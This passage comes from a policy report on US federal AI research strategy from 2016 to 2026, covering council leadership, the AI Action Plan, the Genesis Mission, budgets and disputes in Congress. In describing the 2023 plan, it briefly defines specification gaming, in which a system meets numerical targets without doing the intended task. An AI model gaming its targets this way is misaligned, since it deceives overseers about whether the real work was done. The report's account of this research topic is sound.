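It called for research on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system does what its specification requires and no more. It also called for ways to evaluate and contain AI systems as they became more capable. The 2016 paragraph on long-term safety remained below this new material, with its four lines of research on software that rewrites itself.

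In 2023, the team began by asking how much testing is enough before anyone deploys a system whose behavior is partly unpredictable or hard to explain. It wanted testing methods that would work on very large models and tools that would let researchers outside the wealthiest organizations study those models. It also recommended research on red teaming, in which trusted people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

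The 2023 plan is more direct about the worst outcomes. It refers to "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities), whether it arises through self-modification or by other means. It also describes specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task its designers intended.

But the passage on these risks is less useful as a research agenda than the one it replaced. The 2016 paragraph named specific problems to work on, such as how to confine a system during testing. The 2023 passage concludes only that long-term risks are hard to quantify and need more research. Elsewhere, the 2023 strategy mentions a need for ways to measure "goal alignment" but does not develop the idea.

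### Progress and spending

The 2019 update lists programs that agencies had funded since the 2016 plan. Its section on safety and security includes two IARPA programs from December 2018 and a DARPA program from February 2019, all meant to protect AI systems from attack. It also cites federal guidance on automated vehicles. None of the programs in that section dealt specifically with long-term safety or with aligning AI systems with human values, although the 2016 plan had called for such research.

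It is hard to tell how much the plan influenced these programs. DARPA and IARPA might have started them anyway, since protecting military and intelligence systems is part of their work. The Select Committee also asked the working group that was drafting the plan to design a way to track it, so the arrangement had little independence.

The 2023 writers proposed metrics for future progress reports, which agencies are to update every three years. The metrics include:

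- spending on AI research, education and training
- the number of scholarships, fellowships and traineeships
- the number of programs that involve several agencies
- spending on a proposed National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to data and computing, along with its users and datasets
- the number of federally supported facilities for testing AI

These are easy to count, but they measure money and activity more than results. None measures whether AI systems have become safer or separates safety research from other AI research. An agency could do well on every metric without funding any work on long-term risks.

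The spending record has similar limits. The working group reports AI spending in an annual supplement to the president's budget. The 2023 update describes "a notable increase" in federally funded AI research since 2019 but gives no amount in that passage. In January 2021, the Trump White House said it was committed to doubling investment in AI research, which was a goal rather than a measure of what agencies had spent. Even an exact total would not show how much of the increase came from the plans, because agencies choose their own projects and Congress sets their budgets.

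### Executive directors from 2017 to 2025

Afua Bruce left the post of executive director in 2017. Kontos held it by the time of the 2018 rosters and still held it in June 2019, but those documents do not show when she started or left, or whether anyone served between her and Bruce.

Koizumi joined OSTP in January 2021 and was its acting director for a time before Lander arrived. The May 2023 roster lists him as the council's acting executive director, and a biography he provided for a 2024 ministerial meeting of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, still gives him that title. The biography does not give the date he took over, so it is uncertain who held the post between June 2019 and his appointment. It is also uncertain who held it in the last months of the Biden administration.

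Koizumi was the council's acting executive director under Biden from at least May 2023 into 2024, while also serving as one of OSTP's most senior officials. OSTP's staff list for October 2023 gives his title as principal deputy director for policy and lists no executive director of the council. His seniority probably gave the council more influence inside the White House, but his other job probably left him less time for it.

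## The second Trump administration, 2025 and 2026

Michael Kratsios, who led White House work on AI in Trump's first term, now leads the whole council. He has been OSTP director since March 2025 and, unlike Kelvin Droegemeier before him, is also the president's science adviser. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, lists two other jobs he held in the first term: US chief technology officer and acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering.

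### The current officeholders

The most recent roster is in the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), an annual report on federal computing research published in May. It lists Kratsios as chair and Lisa Friedersdorf of OSTP as executive director. In October 2023, under Biden, OSTP listed Friedersdorf as assistant director for critical minerals and materials. The roster does not show when she became executive director, or whether anyone held the post between Kei Koizumi and her.

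No public roster from 2025 or 2026 appears to name the co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI or the AI subcommittee. The 2019 and 2023 research plans listed them, so the names are missing partly because there is no newer plan. As OSTP director, Kratsios should by law be one of the Select Committee's co-chairs, but there is no record of who now holds the rotating seat.

Ethan Klein is the US chief technology officer and an associate director of OSTP. The Senate confirmed him in December 2025 (Collins, 2025, *White House Names Former OSTP Adviser Ethan Klein*). His job includes guiding AI policy, but it does not make him a co-chair of either AI committee.

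### The fourth research plan

On April 29, 2025, NITRD's coordination office, acting for OSTP, asked the public how the Biden administration's 2023 plan could be "rewritten." The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set a May 29 deadline for responses. The contact was Faisal D'Souza, who had worked on all three earlier plans.

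The new plan was to cover three to five years and concentrate on research that industry was unlikely to fund, which was also the criterion in 2016. The notice suggested many subjects, including the mathematics of AI, new kinds of hardware, AI for scientific discovery, and systems that can reason in changing conditions. It did not use the word "safety", and the closest subject it mentioned was "standards, security and reliability".

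NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* contains 333 responses, excluding duplicates and off-topic submissions. The 2023 update had drawn just over 60. Officials also planned to use comments that people had already submitted on a separate document, the AI Action Plan.

No new research plan appears to have come out by early December 2026. It is not among the office's six policy memoranda of this term, listed on OSTP's *Science* page, or the ten latest items on the White House page for OSTP news, which run from May to October 2026. The latest official statement about the plan seems to be on NITRD's page of responses, which in March 2026 still described what the plan "will" do. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still owed an AI plan, probably meaning this one.

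The plan is also late under the National AI Initiative Act, which requires an update at least every three years. It was due in January 2026 if counted from the legal deadline for the 2023 plan, or in May 2026 if counted from that plan's publication.

### What officials have said about safety research

The best evidence of what the new research plan might contain on safety is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The White House recommended publishing the research plan and, according to AIP, wanted it to prioritize "fundamental advancements" in interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its results), control, and robustness.

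Part of the reason was that the White House saw unpredictable systems as a problem for high-stakes national security work, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The Action Plan therefore also called for a DARPA program on the same three areas.

The May 2026 budget supplement gives a more detailed account of what agencies are working on. Its research priorities for AI closely follow the strategies of the 2023 plan, with some changes:

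| Strategy in the 2023 plan | Closest priority in May 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Long-term investment | Next-generation AI research |
| Human-AI collaboration | Human-AI collaboration to raise productivity |
| Ethical, legal and societal implications | No separate priority |
| Safety and security | Security and resilience |
| Shared datasets and environments | Datasets, testbeds and training resources |
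| Standards and benchmarks | Standards, benchmarks and evaluation |
| Research workforce | Moved to a general education and workforce category |
| Partnerships | Partnerships for competitiveness |
| International collaboration | Part of the partnerships priority |

The heading no longer includes the word "safety", but some of the safety research remains. Under security and resilience, agencies are to work on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems, as well as on cyberattacks and the manipulation of models. This is more specific than the 2023 passage on long-term risk. Earlier plans had also raised existential risk and ways to confine a system during testing, but the supplement's AI section mentions neither.

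The administration requested $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026, out of $7.8 billion for all computing research NITRD coordinates. The supplement reports spending by agency and broad subject, so it does not show how much of the $2.8 billion would go to security and resilience.

The supplement also came out too late to affect the budget it describes. The president sent that budget to Congress on May 2, 2025, and the supplement followed a year later, after Congress had passed the year's science appropriations. The supplement is also the annual AI report that the 2020 act requires, so members of Congress voted without it.

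### Strategy inside and outside the council

The research plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023 were all council documents, but most of the second Trump administration's AI strategy has come directly from OSTP or the president. Besides the Action Plan, the main documents are the White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025); Kratsios's (2026) report on American science in *Science*, subtitled *A New Golden Age*; and the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026).

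| Document | Signed by | Office responsible | Council's role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Michael Kratsios, David Sacks, Marco Rubio | OSTP | None assigned; three White House officials led the work |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | President Trump | Energy Department, under the science adviser's general leadership | Coordinates the agencies taking part |
| *Science*, July 2026 | Michael Kratsios | OSTP | Presented as the director's own report |
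| Research priorities for fiscal 2028, July 2026 | Michael Kratsios, Russell Vought | OSTP and OMB | One of several ways for agencies to coordinate regional investment |
| National security strategy, August 2026 | No signed letter at the front | OSTP director, by law | None mentioned in the overview |

Kratsios leads both OSTP and the council, so a document he is involved in is not necessarily the council's work. The difference matters mainly to the agencies, because they have seats on the committees that council plans go through, while OSTP decides how much to consult them on its own documents.

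### The AI Action Plan

Trump ordered the Action Plan in Executive Order 14179, signed on January 23, 2025. The science adviser (Kratsios), the White House "AI and Crypto Czar" (Sacks) and the national security adviser led the work on it. Rubio signed the plan as national security adviser. According to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan hearing charter* (2026), OSTP led the drafting, drew on more than 10,000 public comments and will oversee the plan's implementation.

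The Action Plan covers much more than research. In *AI Action Plan hearing testimony*, Kratsios (2026) said its priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington think tank, checked all 103 recommendations against public evidence as of August 27, 2026:

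| Status | Recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Public administrative output completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The auditors found that agencies had done best on recommendations they could meet just by issuing a document. The research plan is such a document, and NITRD had collected the public comments for it before the Action Plan came out, so it is odd that the research plan has taken so long.

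The work closest to safety has gone further at NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced AI models. The center has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results.

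Biosecurity policy was further behind. The auditors found no government-wide replacement for the 2024 rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which someone could misuse to make a pathogen. OSTP has since added a national policy on the subject to its list of memoranda.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the only major AI initiative of this term in which Trump gave the council a defined job. He launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The order requires the Energy Department to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories.

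The secretary of energy runs the mission within the department. The science adviser provides "general leadership," which includes coordinating the other agencies through the council. The order sets out how the two are to choose the mission's scientific problems:

1. Within 60 days, the secretary sends the science adviser a list of at least 20 national challenges in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors.
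2. Within another 30 days, the adviser reviews the list and works with the council's agencies to expand it.
3. Agencies in the mission use the platform for research on those challenges.
4. Each year, the secretary updates the list in consultation with the adviser and the council.

The adviser also uses the council to bring agencies together to find useful data, avoid duplicating work, and plan joint funding or prizes. Clinton set up the council in 1993 for much the same purpose. But the council still controls no money, and the Energy Department owns the platform and must meet most of the order's deadlines. The department had until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge.

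The order's safeguards deal with security, covering classified information, supply chains, cybersecurity and the vetting of outside users. The mission's stated tasks do not include research on making AI systems themselves safer, though an agency could propose it as a challenge.

### The July 2026 report and research priorities

The day after the Senate confirmed Kratsios, Trump wrote to him asking how to renew American science. The letter was modeled on the one that led Vannevar Bush, Franklin Roosevelt's science adviser, to write *Science: The Endless Frontier* in 1945. Kratsios delivered his answer on July 21, 2026.

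Kratsios argued that the system Bush designed no longer fits. Companies now spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than triple what government and higher education spend combined. Breakthroughs in some fields have slowed even though public funding has grown, and researchers often spend half their time on paperwork. He recommended funding individual scientists more directly, trying new kinds of grants, setting national goals, and preparing research institutions for AI.

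The annex will probably have more practical effect than the report. It is a memorandum on research priorities for fiscal 2028, in which Kratsios and Russell Vought, the OMB director, tell agencies what to consider in their budget requests. Agencies with at least $3 billion a year for research and development also had 90 days to send the two men a plan for making the recommended changes in how they fund research. OMB's involvement gives this guidance more force than a council plan, which leaves agencies to set their own priorities.

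On AI, the memorandum is almost entirely about using the technology for science. Agencies are to support models trained for particular scientific fields, collect data for them, and connect AI to laboratory instruments. The Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, is a "central" priority. Because private investment in AI is already large, agencies should favor work that companies are unlikely to do.

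None of these AI priorities concerns interpretability, control or robustness, even though the Action Plan had called for progress on all three a year earlier. Agencies can still request money for such work, but without a new research plan they have less White House guidance to cite in support.

In September 2025, Kratsios and Vought had issued a similar memorandum for fiscal 2027. AI and quantum computing topped its list of research priorities, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

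### The August 2026 security strategy

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires the OSTP director to send Congress a science and technology strategy after each National Security Strategy. The August 2026 document meets that requirement. It sets three priorities for military advantage, which are AI and autonomy, undersea technology, and space technology, and updates OSTP's list of technologies critical to national security.

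Stan counted 15 critical areas on the list, with 12 subfields under AI and autonomy. The list did not include open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run, although the May budget supplement had made wider access to such models a research priority. The omission may not reflect a change of policy, since OSTP described its lists as incomplete.

### The president's outside advisers

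The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is separate from the National Science and Technology Council, though the two are easy to confuse. Blevins treats them as two distinct advisory councils alongside OSTP. PCAST brings in advisers from companies, universities and elsewhere outside the government. It does not coordinate agencies and did not write any of the national AI research plans.

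Trump's January 2025 order re-established PCAST with room for up to 24 members and, according to AI Directory, named Kratsios and Sacks as co-chairs. *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026), from the education research association AERA, reports that Trump named 13 members on March 25, 2026. That was eight months after the Action Plan came out, so those members had no part in the plan as a council.

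Sacks had more influence through his other job, as the president's special adviser for AI and crypto. In that role he helped lead the Action Plan and signed it, and the Genesis Mission order directs the energy secretary to work with him on partnerships with outside organizations. He has no known post on the National Science and Technology Council. He was still at the White House in February 2026, when *Letter to restore STEM research funding, provide transparency on PCAST* (Foushee, 2026) addressed him as "Chairman Sacks."

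Lynne Parker, who co-chaired the task force that wrote the 2016 plan and later co-chaired the AI subcommittee, became PCAST's executive director. Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions* reported her selection before Trump took office, and Wikipedia's *Executive Office appointments of the second Trump administration* gives her start date as January 20, 2025. Parker's post serves the outside advisers, while Friedersdorf, who has a similar title, manages committees of federal officials. These sources do not show whether Parker or Sacks has since left.

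### Staff and money

The administration requested $7.965 million for OSTP's own budget in fiscal 2027, the same amount Congress provided in each of the two previous years. The number of full-time positions rose from 24 in fiscal 2025 to an estimated 33 in 2026, and the request would keep it at 33, fewer than the 42 in Biden's request for fiscal 2024. These counts exclude staff on loan from other agencies.

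There is no comparable recent figure for NITRD's coordination office. The $7.8 billion in the budget supplement is the agencies' research money, not the office's budget.

The larger changes are at the agencies that carry out the plans. The House Science Committee compared the fiscal 2027 request with what Congress had provided for 2026:

| Agency or activity | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
| --- | --- | --- |
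| National Science Foundation | $8.8 billion | $4.0 billion |
| NIST | $1,847 million | $854 million |
| NIST's work on AI measurement and standards | $56 million | $73 million |

About two-thirds of the proposed cut at NIST comes from removing one-time projects that members of Congress had added for 2026, which makes the cut less severe than it looks. The request would raise the budget of NIST's AI center to $27 million and add 34 staff positions for AI, one more than the total number of staff funded by OSTP's appropriation.

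Most of the proposed cut to the National Science Foundation has no such explanation. The agency is a major funder of university computer science research and has helped lead the AI research plans since 2016. The request would reduce its main research and education funding from about $8.1 billion to $3.4 billion.

### The dispute in Congress

The two parties have argued mainly about the agencies' money and staff, and much less about OSTP's. Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026) reports that at a House hearing on January 14, 2026, Democrats asked how agencies could carry out the Action Plan after losing so many employees. Several members also doubted that the 2026 budget request was large enough. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, broadly supported the Action Plan but thought it did too little about the risks of AI, AIP reported.

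On July 22, the day after he released his report, Kratsios acknowledged that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The administration announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission the same day. It defended its plans by arguing that AI, quantum computing and advanced manufacturing were central to staying ahead of China, according to IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026).

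Many members praised that focus on strategic technologies, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. Democrats agreed that the United States should lead in science but questioned whether the budget would adequately support NIH, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department's Office of Science.

Kratsios has a reasonable case that more money does not guarantee more discoveries and that the government should not fund what companies will. But his own memorandum says that the government's advantage lies in basic research whose benefits are distant, and the National Science Foundation exists largely to fund such research. If agencies' budgets shrink by half, they could devote a larger share to basic research, as the memorandum asks, and still do less of it.
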